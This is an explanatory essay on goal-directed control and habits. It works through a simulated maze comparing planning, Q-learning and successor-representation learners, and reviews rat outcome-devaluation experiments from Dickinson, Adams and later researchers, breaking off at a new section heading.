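# Goal-directed control and habits: how each responds when actions stop having their usual effects

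## Two ways to control an action: by its outcome or by habit

Psychologists and neuroscientists distinguish two ways of controlling a learned action. In goal-directed control, a person or an animal chooses an action because it will bring about a result they want. A habit is an action that a situation triggers because the person has often repeated it or gained something by it there, regardless of what it would lead to now. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, by Drummond and Niv, introduces the distinction with the example of someone who has just moved house. That person can work out a new way home from work, but may take the old turn and head for the old address while talking to a friend or listening to the radio.

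Before the move, an observer could not tell whether goal-directed control or habit was at work, because both produce the same turn at the same junction. They produce different behaviour when circumstances change, so research on the distinction consists largely of experiments that change something and then measure how soon behaviour adjusts.

Both ways of acting have their uses. Drummond and Niv point out that people form habits because those actions have consistently led to good results, and habits can fit their surroundings closely. Someone walking home out of habit, for instance, still turns left at the correct corner. Planning takes effort and time. Habit is more likely to take over when something else occupies the driver's attention, as the radio does in the example.

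An agent is whatever acts. The situation is what the agent faces at a given moment, such as a particular junction at the end of a working day. The action is what the agent does there, such as turning left, and the outcome is the event that the action produces, such as arriving at a certain front door. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every situation.

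Contingency is how much an outcome depends on an action. A simple measure is the probability of the outcome with the action minus its probability without it. Suppose a rat gets a food pellet in half of the minutes when it presses a lever and in none of the others. The contingency is 0.5. If the rat also starts getting pellets in half of the minutes when it doesn't press, the contingency falls to zero, even though food follows pressing as often as before.

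A policy does not specify how the agent selects its actions. Two drivers might make the same turn at every junction in town, one using a mental map and the other out of habit, and a complete list of their turns would not show which driver used the map.

### Dickinson's two conditions

Much of the modern work rests on a definition by Anthony Dickinson, an experimental psychologist at Cambridge. He calls an action goal-directed if two representations combine to produce it, one of the causal relation between the action and the outcome, and one of how much the outcome is worth to the agent now. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, a set of lecture notes on the philosophy of behavioural science, matches these roughly to what philosophers call belief and desire, and to what decision theorists call subjective probability and preference.

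The notes give the example of a host who pours Zak a drink because she believes that pouring will fill his glass and she wants it full. If Zak says he has had enough, she still believes that pouring would fill the glass, but she no longer has a reason to do it. If Zak is thirsty but she sees that the jug is empty, she still wants his glass full, but she no longer believes that tipping the jug would fill it. She would stop in both cases only if her pouring depended on both the belief and the desire.

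Dickinson's definition requires that the right belief and the right desire produce the action, not just that the person has them. After enough dinners, the sight of an empty glass may set off the pouring, even in a host who wants the glass full. Her pouring is then a habit that agrees with her wishes. It will keep agreeing with them only while things stay the same, because the strength of the link between glass and pouring depends on what pouring led to in the past and how rewarding that was then, and Zak's refusal changes neither.

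This makes the definition hard to apply just by watching an animal. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, another lecture on the subject, describes a rat that gets food for pressing a lever and starts to press more often. Two explanations predict this behavior. The rat may press because it has learned that pressing brings food, which it wants, or the food may have strengthened a link between the room and the pressing.

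Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, made a similar point in a dispute over when scientists may credit animals with beliefs and desires. Behaviour that evolution has fitted to an animal's surroundings will look rational in natural conditions even if no belief or desire causes it. They argued that the only way to find out whether one does is to test the animal where the contingencies differ from the natural ones. *Hierarchical Action Control* accordingly defines goal-directed actions by how they respond to tests. They must be sensitive both to changes in their causal relation to their consequences and to changes in the value of those consequences.

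These tests provide weaker evidence for habits. If a rat keeps pressing after a change, that is evidence against goal-directed control, but it doesn't show that the situation triggers the pressing. Heyes and Dickinson themselves acknowledged that the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, noted that the field had no established test that gives positive evidence of a habit, and they tried to build one. They trained rats to make a different response to each of two signals, with the same food as the reward for both. The rats' responding did not depend on whether they still wanted the food, and each signal triggered its own response. A link between situation and action should produce this second result, which a failure to adapt cannot show on its own.

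### Three kinds of change

Moving house changes what an outcome is worth. The usual left turn still leads to the old house, but getting there is no longer useful. Roadworks change what an action does. The driver still wants to reach her house, but the usual turn no longer gets her there. New shopfronts and a repainted sign change how the junction looks, but the house is still worth reaching and the turn still leads to it.

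Goal-directed control can adjust without new practice when an outcome loses its value or a road is blocked, because each changes something the choice depends on. If the driver hears that the road is closed, she can plan another route before she gets near the barrier. The report cannot change her habit, because the link between junction and turn strengthens or weakens only when she makes the turn and finds it rewarding or disappointing. To weaken it, she would have to drive up to the barrier, probably more than once.

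A change in the street's appearance is liable to disrupt the driver's habit, because the altered street may not trigger it. Goal-directed control does not need to change as long as the driver can tell that this is still the same junction, since the best action is the same as yesterday's.

Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reviews experiments from his laboratory in which rats learned to press a lever for food. They had a little training in one chamber and then much more in a second chamber that looked, smelled and felt different. After this training, the experimenters gave the rats an aversion to the food in every chamber they would use for testing. In the second chamber, the aversion did not reduce the rats' pressing, which is the mark of a habit. In a third chamber, where they had never been trained, the aversion reduced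 their pressing, so the behavior was goal-directed again.

Bouton thinks that knowledge of what an action leads to carries over fairly well to new places, while a habit carries over less well and suppresses that knowledge without erasing it. He limits the claim to his own animals and methods. If he is right, a habit fails to respond to two changes that matter for success and may respond to a change of place, which does not matter. Losing the habit in a strange chamber did his rats no harm because goal-directed control could take over, but an agent with only the habit would have no other way to control the action.

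### What "at once" means

Goal-directed control adapts on the first choice after the agent learns that the effects of its actions have changed, which may be well after the change itself. A driver who has not heard about roadworks will still arrive at the barrier, however carefully she plans. Writers often describe goal-directed control as adapting immediately, but *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) includes the necessary condition that the agent has information about the change.

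Bouton gives an example from his own life. He was driving to his laboratory when he realised that it was Sunday and that he had meant to go to the grocery store, so he changed course.

In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then tested them without pellets when they were less hungry. The reduction in hunger had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had already eaten the pellets in the less hungry state. Heyes and Dickinson report the same pattern for rats shifted from hunger to thirst, whose behaviour changed only if they had earlier had the chance to consume the sucrose solution and the food pellets while thirsty. Apparently, a rat's needs can change without changing how much it values a particular food, and it has to consume the food in the new state to learn its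 new value.

Salt may be an exception. Dolan and Dayan describe rats that had learned to find a salty stimulus repulsive but were attracted to it the first time they encountered it while short of salt. However, that experiment tested reactions to a signal, not an action the rats had learned to perform for salt, so it does not overturn the lever results.

The rats in the hunger experiments lacked a meal, and no amount of extra lever-pressing while hungry would have replaced it. Goal-directed control needs information about the outcome or the action's effects, but it needs no new practice, in the sense that the agent does not have to repeat the action and experience the new result. To make sure that a rat is not learning from new results during a test, experimenters withhold the outcome altogether, which they call an extinction test. As Bouton explains, the rat then never gets the spoiled food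 for pressing, so any drop in pressing that the spoiling causes must come from combining two things it already knew.

Knowing about a change makes it possible to adapt but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a driver may go to her old address out of habit even though she knows she has moved.

### From Thorndike to Dickinson

Habit is the older of the two ideas and goes back to the American psychologist Edward Thorndike. Blaisdell (2008) describes Thorndike's law of effect, set out in 1898 and 1911, as the first general theory of instrumental learning, the learning of new actions from their results. Under this law, a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and the action that came before the reward. An animal rewarded with food for pressing a lever acquires a tendency to press when it sees the lever, without learning that pressing produces food. Thorndike also proposed a law of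 exercise, by which people tend to repeat earlier actions whether or not those actions were rewarded. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* describes this second law as less well known, but it is the reason repetition, as well as reward, is counted as a source of habit.

Theories of this type dominated psychology in the first half of the twentieth century. Their supporters often compared the brain to a telephone switchboard that connected incoming signals to outgoing movements. Edward Tolman objected that this view reduced a rat learning a maze to an animal that responds more and more "helplessly" to one stimulus after another. He proposed instead that rats form a map of their environment, later known as a cognitive map. As evidence, he cited rats that seemed to learn the layout of a maze without any reward.

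The two views imply different behavior when an animal's circumstances change. If the animal has learned what its actions lead to, it should stop pressing a lever when the food loses its appeal or when pressing no longer produces food. If it has learned only to press in that situation, it should keep pressing after either change until new experience alters the link between the situation and pressing. This was hard to test in mazes. Dolan and Dayan note that experimenters find it hard to control which stimuli a moving animal responds to, that finding one's way may draw on special mechanisms for geometry, and that a rat may approach a place associated with food regardless of what its movements cause. Later researchers turned to simpler actions, mostly lever-pressing.

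Dickinson's 1985 paper on actions and habits drew the two traditions together. When the food lost its value, rats with limited training behaved as Tolman would have predicted, and rats with extended training behaved more as Thorndike would have. Dickinson concluded that "the same activity can be either an action or a habit", depending on the training. He called behaviour that is insensitive to the outcome's value autonomous, and he attributed it to what the rat experiences during training rather than to the sheer amount of training. A practised rat presses at a steady rate and gets food at a steady rate, so it stops experiencing any connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets. Bouton describes this as the dominant idea about how actions turn into habits, and adds that surprisingly few experiments have tested whether it explains the habits that come with long practice.

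In Dickinson's own data, even rats that clearly took the food's lost value into account kept pressing a little, and he suspected that this remaining pressing was habitual. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes* concludes from this that "goal-directed" and "habitual" describe processes, and that both can contribute to a single action. Theories of habit still roughly follow this view. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, write that current theories assume two separate but interacting systems, and that it is unclear how the two interact when a person has to act quickly.

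The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and his colleagues later matched goal-directed control to what machine learning calls model-based learning, and habit to model-free learning. Model-based learning uses knowledge of what leads to what to compute the best action. Model-free learning stores a value for each action but keeps no record of where that value came from.

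## A simulated maze: why one controller changes at once and the other lags

A small maze can show where the difference between model-based and model-free learning comes from. A simulated rat starts each trial at a junction with two doors. The left door leads to room A, where it can go to a piece of cheese or an empty corner. The right door leads to room B, where it can go to a dish of water or some carrots. The trial ends when it reaches one of these four places. The cheese is worth 4 to the rat, the empty corner 0, the water 2 and the carrots 3. A list like this, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers, is a utility function.

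The best plan is to go left and eat the cheese. A rat with either kind of controller will learn to do that, but the two controllers store different things.

### Learning the maze

A rat with a model-based controller, or planner for short, remembers where each action leads and what each outcome is worth. It works out the value of a door when it has to choose one. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, define the value Q(s, a) as the reward to expect from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. A state is simply a situation. The definition refers back to itself:

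Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, the sum runs over every state that could come next, and "max" picks out the best action available there. At the end of a trial there is nothing left to choose, so the value is just what the outcome is worth. Every move in this maze has a certain result, so each sum has only one term:

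Value of left = max(4, 0) = 4

Value of right = max(2, 3) = 3

A rat with a model-free controller keeps six numbers, one for each door and one for each of the four places, and nothing else. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, changes one of these numbers after every step:

New Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + 0.5 × [r + max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the rat gets on that step. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the step turned out to be worth and the number the rat had stored. The 0.5 is the learning rate, so each experience closes half the gap. Many versions also discount later rewards, but this one doesn't.

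Suppose all six values start at 0 and the rat wanders at random. The first time it goes left and eats the cheese, the value of going to the cheese rises from 0 to 2. The value of the left door stays at 0, because everything in room A still had a stored value of 0 when the rat walked through the door. If the rat eats the cheese on every visit to room A, the left door's value rises to 1 on the second trip, 2 on the third, 3.25 on the fifth and 3.96 on the tenth. After ten trips through the right door to the carrots, that door's value is 2.97. The rest of this section rounds these two values to 4 and 3.

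The planner has the same two values as soon as it has seen each place once. It updates its estimate for the door as soon as it learns about the cheese, whereas Q-learning needs repeated trips to pass that information back from the cheese to the door. This difference is the whole reason for the lag, and it will matter again when something changes.

### When the cheese loses its value

After training, both rats always take the door with the higher value. Each rat then eats some of the same cheese in another cage and falls ill, so the cheese is now worth 0 to it. Neither rat has been back in the maze since.

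The planner recalculates. Left is now worth max(0, 0) = 0 and right is still worth 3, so it goes right on the next trial.

The Q-learner still has a value of 4 stored for the left door, so it goes left. In room A, the stored value for the cheese is also 4, as expected, so the door's value doesn't change. The first prediction error comes when the Q-learner reaches the cheese, and the value of going to the cheese falls from 4 to 2. On the second trial it goes left again and finds a value of only 2 in room A, so the left door's value falls from 4 to 3, the same as the right door's. If it breaks the tie by going left again, the left door's value falls to 2, and the Q-learner goes right from the fourth trial on.

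The rat knows about the cheese but can't use that knowledge to correct the stored number. Drummond and Niv explain that a stored value is a total of expected future reward, and the controller has no record of what went into it. Nothing links the 4 at the left door to cheese, so the rat can't tell which stored values the illness should affect.

The Q-learner also lags when the rat's own needs change. If a very thirsty rat values water at 5, the planner goes right and drinks, but the Q-learner goes left for cheese as usual. Niv, Joel and Dayan, in *A normative perspective on motivation*, treat a motivational state as a mapping from outcomes to utilities, so in the maze each motivational state has its own list of four numbers. They suggest that habits can direct behaviour properly only in the motivational states the animal was in during training.

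The Q-learner recovers because feedback updates its values. If the updates stop, the left door's value stays at 4 and the rat goes left forever. A frozen policy has the same problem because it is a trained policy whose parameters no longer change.

In an extinction test, a rat finds no food, and the resulting prediction error lowers its stored values during the test. The values fall just as fast in a rat whose food is still good as in one whose food has been spoiled, so model-free learning predicts no difference between the two. Experimenters therefore compare rats whose food they have spoiled with rats whose food they have left alone, or compare two actions in the same rat.

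### When the doors change places

The next test uses two newly trained rats that still like cheese. The experimenter rebuilds the maze so that the left door leads to room B and the right door to room A, then shows each rat the new layout without letting it choose a door.

The planner changes two entries in its map. Left is now worth max(2, 3) = 3 and right is worth max(4, 0) = 4, so on the next trial it goes right and gets the cheese.

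The Q-learner goes left because the left door's stored value is 4 and the right door's is 3. It arrives in room B, where the best stored value is 3, and the left door's value falls to 3.5. Each further trip halves the remaining gap between that value and 3. The table gives the left door's stored value after each change, assuming that the rat keeps going left. The right door's value stays at 3.

| Trips through the left door since the change | Cheese worthless | Doors swapped |
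|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.125 |

After the swap, the left door's value starts to fall one trip earlier, because the change is directly behind the door instead of a step further on. Yet this is the change the rat never recovers from. In exact arithmetic, the left door's value never drops to 3, so a rat that always picks the door with the higher value keeps eating carrots and never tries the right door, where the cheese is.

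Bad cheese lowers the value of going left below the stored value of going right, so the rat stops going left. After the swap, left is only slightly disappointing, so the rat has no reason to try right and discover the better reward there.

The rat can discover the swap by exploring. If it tries the right door once, it arrives in room A, where the cheese has a stored value of 4, and the right door's stored value rises from 3 to 3.5. A rat that had already made two trips to the left would have 3.25 stored for the left door, so a single try would be enough to make the right door's value higher. The model of Daw and colleagues includes a common rule for exploration, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power βQ, where Q is the action's stored value and β sets how strongly the agent favours the best option. With β at 1, a rat with values of 4 for the left door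 and 3 for the right goes right on about 27% of trials. It would discover the swap quickly, but before the swap it would also have got carrots instead of cheese on about a quarter of its trials.

### Storing destinations instead of values

One of the controllers between these two uses the successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. For each action, the agent stores how often it expects to visit each later state if it keeps behaving as it does now. It stores how much each state is worth in a separate list. To value an action, it multiplies the expected visits to each state by that state's worth and adds up the results, without searching through the maze.

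For a trained rat, the entry for the left door is one visit to the cheese and none to the other three places, and the entry for the right door is one visit to the carrots. When the cheese becomes worthless, the rat changes one number in its list of values. The left door is now worth 1 × 0 = 0 and the right door 1 × 3 = 3, so the rat goes right on the next trial, just as the planner does.

When the doors change places, the stored destinations are wrong. The entry for left is still cheese, so left is still worth 4 and the rat goes left. If the rat corrects its entries by half on each trip, after one trip the entry for left is half a visit to the cheese and half a visit to the carrots, which is worth 3.5. After two trips it is worth 3.25. These values match the Q-learner's, and the rat gets stuck at the same point.

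This controller can choose wrongly even when only the values change. The thirsty rat that values water at 5 should go right and choose the water in room B. But it has always chosen the carrots there, so its entry for the right door still lists carrots, which are worth only 3. It therefore goes left for a 4. The stored destinations depend on the old policy, so they mislead the rat whenever the new values call for a different choice later in the maze.

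Miller, Ludvig and colleagues write in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that an agent with predictive representations of this sort avoids much of the computation that planning requires and keeps some of its flexibility. They consider this a plausible account of some goal-directed behaviour in people.

Another compromise is to plan a little way ahead and use stored values for the rest. Daw and colleagues describe this as commonplace in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how agents learn from reward. In the maze, its strengths and weaknesses are the reverse of the successor representation's. If the rat looks one step ahead, to the room behind each door, and uses the stored value of that room, it adapts to the swap at once. It sees that right now leads to room A, which has a stored value of 4, and goes right. If instead the cheese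 goes bad, the stored value of room A is still 4, so the rat goes left. One taste lowers that value to 2, and on the next trial the rat goes right.

In a method called Dyna, which Miller and colleagues also describe, the rat uses its model of the world to generate imaginary experiences and updates its stored values from them. Three imagined trips to the worthless cheese would lower the left door's value to 2 before the rat took a step. The updating takes as long as before, but the rat can do it while nothing depends on its choice.

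Miller and colleagues argue that "model-based" is a matter of degree, because so many mixtures are possible. That seems right for the maze at least, where the useful question is which facts a controller stores separately. An agent can correct one fact without changing others only if it has stored that fact separately.

### What planning costs

Planning beats the alternatives on every change so far, but an animal might still use another method because planning takes much more computation in larger mazes. With two choices in a row, a planner has four possible end points to consider. With ten choices there are 1,024, and with thirty there are more than a billion. A Q-learner needs less computation to choose because it compares only two numbers at the start of any of these mazes.

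So a planner has to simplify, for instance by exploring only some of the paths, and its estimates may then be wrong. The model may also contain mistakes, which add up with each step. If a rat's map is right about each step nine times in ten, and the errors are independent, a ten-step forecast is entirely right only about 35% of the time. Drummond and Niv compare this with what expert chess players report. In the middle of a game, the players seldom plan many moves ahead and rely on a trained sense of which positions are good. Near the end, when few moves remain, they work through all the relevant sequences.

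People seem to find planning effortful too. In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) review experiments with the two-step task, a game that separates the two kinds of learning. The player picks one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet, but on 30% of trips it goes to the other one. On the planet, the player picks an alien, who may or may not hand over treasure, and the chances of treasure drift slowly over the session. The two kinds of learner choose differently after an unusual flight that ends in treasure. A model-free learner will pick the same ship again, because picking it led to a reward. A planner will switch, because the other ship is the more reliable way to get back to that planet.

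Most people's choices mix the two. Otto, Gershman and colleagues had players hold two numbers in memory during some trials, and Kool and colleagues report that players showed virtually no sign of planning on those trials. In another experiment, researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the prefrontal cortex, a region important for deliberate control, and the players relied more on model-free learning. These results fit the example of the driver with the radio on, though they concern model-free choice in a game rather than an ingrained habit.

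### Which controller takes over

Daw and colleagues proposed that if a brain has both controllers, the one with the less uncertain estimate directs behavior when they disagree. In their model, each controller estimates a range of possible values for an action, and the animal acts on the average of the narrower range. Uncertainty here means not knowing the true odds. If it is firmly established that an action brings food half of the time, the estimate of its value is certain, even though the next outcome is unpredictable.

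The simulation was a simple version of the usual rat experiment, in which a rat presses a lever to release food and then goes to the tray to get it. Early in training, the planning controller's estimates were more certain than the stored values, because planning makes better use of limited data. With more training, the stored values took over control of the lever press. Planning kept control of going to the tray, which needs less search because it is only one step from the food. In a version with two actions and two foods, planning kept control of both steps even after long training, because the simulated rat had to divide its experience between more actions. These results match the main findings in real rats.

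The change at the lever, however, depends on the random error that Daw and colleagues added to each step of the search to represent the shortcuts a real planner has to take. Without that error, the planning controller would presumably have remained the more certain one, however long the training. The model also assumes that the task may change at any time, so old observations gradually lose their relevance and neither controller ever becomes completely certain. Frequent surprises should therefore favour planning, because they leave the animal with less data that is still relevant, and the planner learns more from the same data.

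The rule can go wrong in the maze when a rat with both controllers has had very long training and its cheese has just gone bad. Its planning controller gives the correct value for left, 0. Its stored value for left is still 4, with a very narrow range, because the illness in the other cage did not widen it. The rat therefore goes left. In room A, the cheese is one step away and planning may take over, in which case the rat leaves the cheese alone. Drummond and Niv report a similar result from an experiment in which rats that were no longer hungry kept pressing a lever but mostly didn't pull the chain that would have completed the sequence.

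Daw and colleagues also used their rule to offer a new explanation for why rats trained while hungry often have to eat the food in a less hungry state before they press less for it. They suggested that the planning controller can already estimate the food's new value, and that the meal makes this estimate certain enough for the planning controller to override the stored-value controller. The usual explanation is that rats learn the new value from the meal. Unlike that explanation, theirs predicts that rats will no longer need the meal if a lesion disables the stored-value controller.

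Kool and colleagues think that the choice between controllers depends on more than accuracy. They propose that the brain tracks how much reward each controller earns in a task, subtracts an amount from the planner's total, and uses planning when enough is left over. The amount subtracted reflects the extra time planning takes and whatever else the person could have done with the same mental effort. A rule of planning whenever there is capacity to spare would not explain how the brain divides limited capacity between several tasks. To support their proposal, they cite experiments in which people given a choice picked the less demanding of two tasks, and others in which people took on demanding tasks for more pay.

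While nothing changes in the maze, planning gains nothing, since both rats eat cheese. When the cheese goes bad, the planner gets carrots on three trials where the Q-learner gets nothing, a total gain of 9. If this happens once in a hundred trials, planning on every trial gains an average of 0.09 per trial, so it isn't worthwhile if the time and effort it takes outweigh that gain. If every outcome were worth ten times as much, the average gain would be 0.9. On this account, people should therefore plan more when the stakes are higher, which a rule based on uncertainty alone does not predict.

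The two-step task turned out to be a poor test of whether people weigh the effort of planning against its benefits. Kool and colleagues simulated many learners, from pure model-free to pure model-based, and found no systematic relation between how much a learner planned and how much reward it earned. They found none in human players either. If planning doesn't increase reward in a task, a failure to plan there is little evidence of whether people make this trade-off.

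Both proposals have the two controllers compete. Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, built an agent that blends them. It computes two versions of what they call an intention, a short list of numbers that its movements depend on. The habitual version depends only on the agent's current and past observations. The goal-directed version also depends on an image of the place the agent is trying to reach. The agent finds this version by searching for an intention that its internal model predicts will lead there. It then acts on an average of the two versions, weighting each by 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of that version's uncertainty.

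As a simplified case, suppose an intention is a single number, with −1 for left and +1 for right. After long training, the habit's intention is −1 with a σ of 0.5, and the goal's is +1 with a σ of 1. The weights (1/σ²) are 4 and 1, so the weighted average is −0.6 and the agent goes left. If the two uncertainties were swapped, the average would be +0.6 and the agent would go right.

Han and colleagues tested their agent in a T-shaped maze with a reward of 1,000 at the left exit and 500 at the right. After training, they cut the left reward to 0, updated the agent's memory of that reward and changed its goal to the right exit. Over the first two trials, a significant number of agents with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training switched to the right exit. Agents with 160,000 or 320,000 steps switched much less. Some agents set off to the left and then turned round.

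In the simulation, unlike in the simple maze, agents with more training took longer to adapt over the long run partly because their goal-directed side was slow to adjust. Han and colleagues think this may be because training keeps the two versions of the intention close to each other. An agent that searches near its habits also has far fewer actions to consider, which they see as a benefit if its habits are varied enough to include something useful. If real brains work like this, some of the slowness to adapt that researchers attribute to habit comes from planning.

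### Habits that store no values

So far the Q-learner has served as the model of habit. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, object to this. A Q-learner picks the action with the highest expected reward, whereas in the older view of habit the animal doesn't evaluate anything. In their model, an action becomes more habitual each time the animal performs it, whether or not it is rewarded. This is closer to Thorndike's law of exercise than to his law of effect.

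In a simple version of the idea, each door has a habit strength between 0 and 1. On every trial, the strength of the door the rat takes moves a small fraction of the way towards 1, and the strength of the other door moves the same fraction of the way towards 0. After long training, the left door's strength is near 1 and the right door's is near 0.

When the cheese goes bad, a rat with only this habit still goes left, and each trip slightly strengthens the habit, so it never stops. The Q-learner gave up after three trips because the reward was lower than its estimate. The habit depends only on how often the rat has repeated the action, so neither bad cheese nor swapped doors weakens it.

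The rat can break the habit of going left only if another controller sends it through the right door often enough. If the fraction is 1%, the habit of going right becomes the stronger one after 69 trips to the right. *Re-aligning models*, by Miller and colleagues, simulates the same sequence. One action is rewarded half of the time and another never is, until the odds reverse after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed part of the model soon favours the newly rewarded action. The habit shifts much later, once the animal has been choosing that action consistently, because habits in this model follow behaviour, whichever controller produced it.

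On their view, the maze example compares two forms of goal-directed control, slow Q-learning and fast planning, because both choose by expected value. The three-trial lag is then that of a slow value learner. A true habit in the maze has no lag of its own, because it responds only to what the rat ends up doing about the change, not to the change itself.

Tests that make food unpleasant can't easily separate the two accounts, since an animal with either kind of habit should keep responding for food it no longer wants. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, an editorial on the debate, lists this persistence as a point of agreement between them. A better test in the maze would be to let the rat learn both values, lock the left door for several hundred trials so that it can only go right, and then unlock it. A Q-learner would go straight back to the left because it still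 has 4 stored for left and 3 for right, while a rat with a habit built from repetition would keep going right.

Miller and colleagues have several reasons for preferring their account. In brain studies, model-free and model-based learning use largely overlapping circuits, mostly the ones that goal-directed behaviour depends on. People with Parkinson's disease, who lose many of the neurons that release dopamine, are relatively unimpaired at learning habits, which is odd if habits come from model-free learning and dopamine carries its prediction errors. The model in *Habits without values* also accounts for the widespread tendency of people and animals to repeat their last choice regardless of how it turned out. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* reports a similar bias towards repeated actions, which doesn't depend directly on past rewards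 and which weakened goal-directed control as repetitions accumulated. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* illustrates the conceptual problem with a dog that gets a treat each time it obeys. Model-free learning describes the dog's behaviour well, but that behaviour is driven entirely by the treats, and a habit is supposed to be independent of its outcome.

*Hierarchical Action Control* argues against the value-free view using evidence from rats that had learned two sequences of actions. When one of the outcomes lost its value, the rats' single responses were insensitive to the change, which looks like habit. But the rats performed the whole sequence that led to that outcome less often, which should not have happened if the sequences were habits formed only by repetition. A defender could reply that the rats chose a sequence for its outcome and then carried it out automatically, so only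 the steps within it were habits. That would preserve the value-free account of habit, but only for pieces of behaviour smaller than a trip through the maze.

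## Rats whose food was made unpleasant

Outcome devaluation is the laboratory version of the bad cheese in the maze. An experimenter first makes an animal want an outcome less, without involving the action that earned it, and then tests whether the animal performs that action less often. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson began using this method with rats at Cambridge around 1980, and much of the evidence that rats have both goal-directed and habitual control comes from versions of their experiment.

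### How the experiment works

A hungry rat learns to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Later, the experimenter gives it the same pellets without any pressing, then injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. After several such pairings, the rat eats far fewer of the pellets. The experimenter then returns it to the lever for an extinction test, in which pressing produces no pellets.

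In the second step, the rat gets the pellets without pressing the lever so that it never becomes ill after pressing. If it did, it might come to avoid the lever itself, and then even a habit could weaken.

Sickness might also make a rat less active or wary of the chamber. Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, dealt with this problem by using two foods. The rats earned one by pressing the lever and received the other whatever they did. Some rats then became ill after eating the earned food, and others after eating the free food. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others. Since both groups had been ill, the difference must come from the rats having learned which food pressing produced.

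The test has to take place without food because the two kinds of control can be told apart only when the food is missing. If pressing delivered the spoiled pellets, a rat with only a habit would also press less once it had tasted them, just as the Q-learner gave up on the cheese. *Hierarchical Action Control* reports that when pressing does deliver the spoiled food, rats with long training stop about as quickly as rats with modest training.

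After the extinction test, experimenters bring the pellets back in a separate test. They do this because a rat may keep pressing in extinction if the injections failed to put it off the food. If it presses less than the comparison rats once pellets arrive, the aversion was real and the rat had failed to act on it in extinction.

Food can be made unpleasant separately from the action but in the same chamber. Adams gave some of his rats the free pellets in the chambers where they had learned to press, to make sure that the aversion would hold there. *Coordination des actions et des habitudes*, a thesis from Bordeaux, describes rats that were insensitive to devaluation when it happened outside the training context. A rat can therefore fail to adjust because of where it learned that the food was bad.

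### More training, less adjustment

In Adams's first attempt, in 1980, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much in extinction, when presses earned nothing, as rats without one. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, recounts that the rats had been trained in one session in which every press earned a pellet, then four half-hour sessions in which a pellet became available about once a minute. In Adams and Dickinson's 1981 experiments, rats earned 50 pellets at one per press and 50 more at about one per nine presses, and those with an aversion to the pellets pressed less than those without one.

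In 1982 Adams tried to find out what made the difference. The table summarises three of his experiments as Nelson describes them. Where a pellet came once every nine or ten presses on average, the number of presses is an estimate based on that ratio.

| Presses | Pellets earned by pressing | Other conditions | Did an aversion reduce pressing in extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | | Yes |
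| 500 | 500 | | No |
| 500 | 100 | Training over 2 days | Yes |
| 500 | 100 | Training over 10 days | No |
| 550 | 100 | | Yes |
| 4,550 | 500 | | No |
| 550 | 100 | About 450 free pellets with the lever withdrawn | No |

The comparison between 100 and 500 pellets is the classic demonstration that long training makes an action insensitive to the value of its outcome. When the rats received pellets again, all those with an aversion pressed less than the comparison rats, however long they had trained. The well-trained rats also disliked the pellets, but this did not reduce their pressing until then.

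The rest of the table makes it unlikely that practice explains this. Rats that pressed about 500 times for 100 pellets adjusted if their training took two days but not if it took ten. The rats given free pellets also failed to adjust, although they had pressed no more than rats that adjusted and had earned no more food by pressing. They differed only in having eaten several hundred extra pellets in the chamber. Dickinson and colleagues later found something similar when they made rats less hungry instead of ill. After long training, eating the pellets while less hungry no longer affected the rats' pressing, because they had more experience of eating pellets while hungry, not because they had more practice at the lever.

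Neither theory of habit from the maze predicts this. Free pellets don't reward pressing, so they should not strengthen a link between the lever and pressing, and they don't make the rat repeat the action. A food's value may become harder to revise after a rat has eaten a lot of it. In the last experiment of the same series, well-trained rats did respond to a loss of hunger when they had eaten more of the pellets while less hungry. Those rats may have had a goal-directed controller that was using an out-of-date value. This explanation fits Adams's rats less well, because they showed their aversion as soon as the pellets returned. However, a rat can dislike a pellet when it tastes it without having remembered beforehand that it would.

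Another possibility is that the chamber comes to act as a signal for food. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned that one signal meant sucrose and another meant pellets. In separate training, they learned to pull a chain for one food and press a lever for the other. After the experimenters made one food unpleasant, the rats worked less for it overall, but its signal still made them work harder for it. Before the test, the rats had never performed either action during the signals, so repetition cannot have linked the signals to the actions. Apparently the signal reminded the rats of the food but not of its lower value. If a chamber in which a rat has eaten 500 pellets has the same effect, the rat could keep pressing for unwanted food without having a habit in the strict sense.

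### When food depends on time instead of effort

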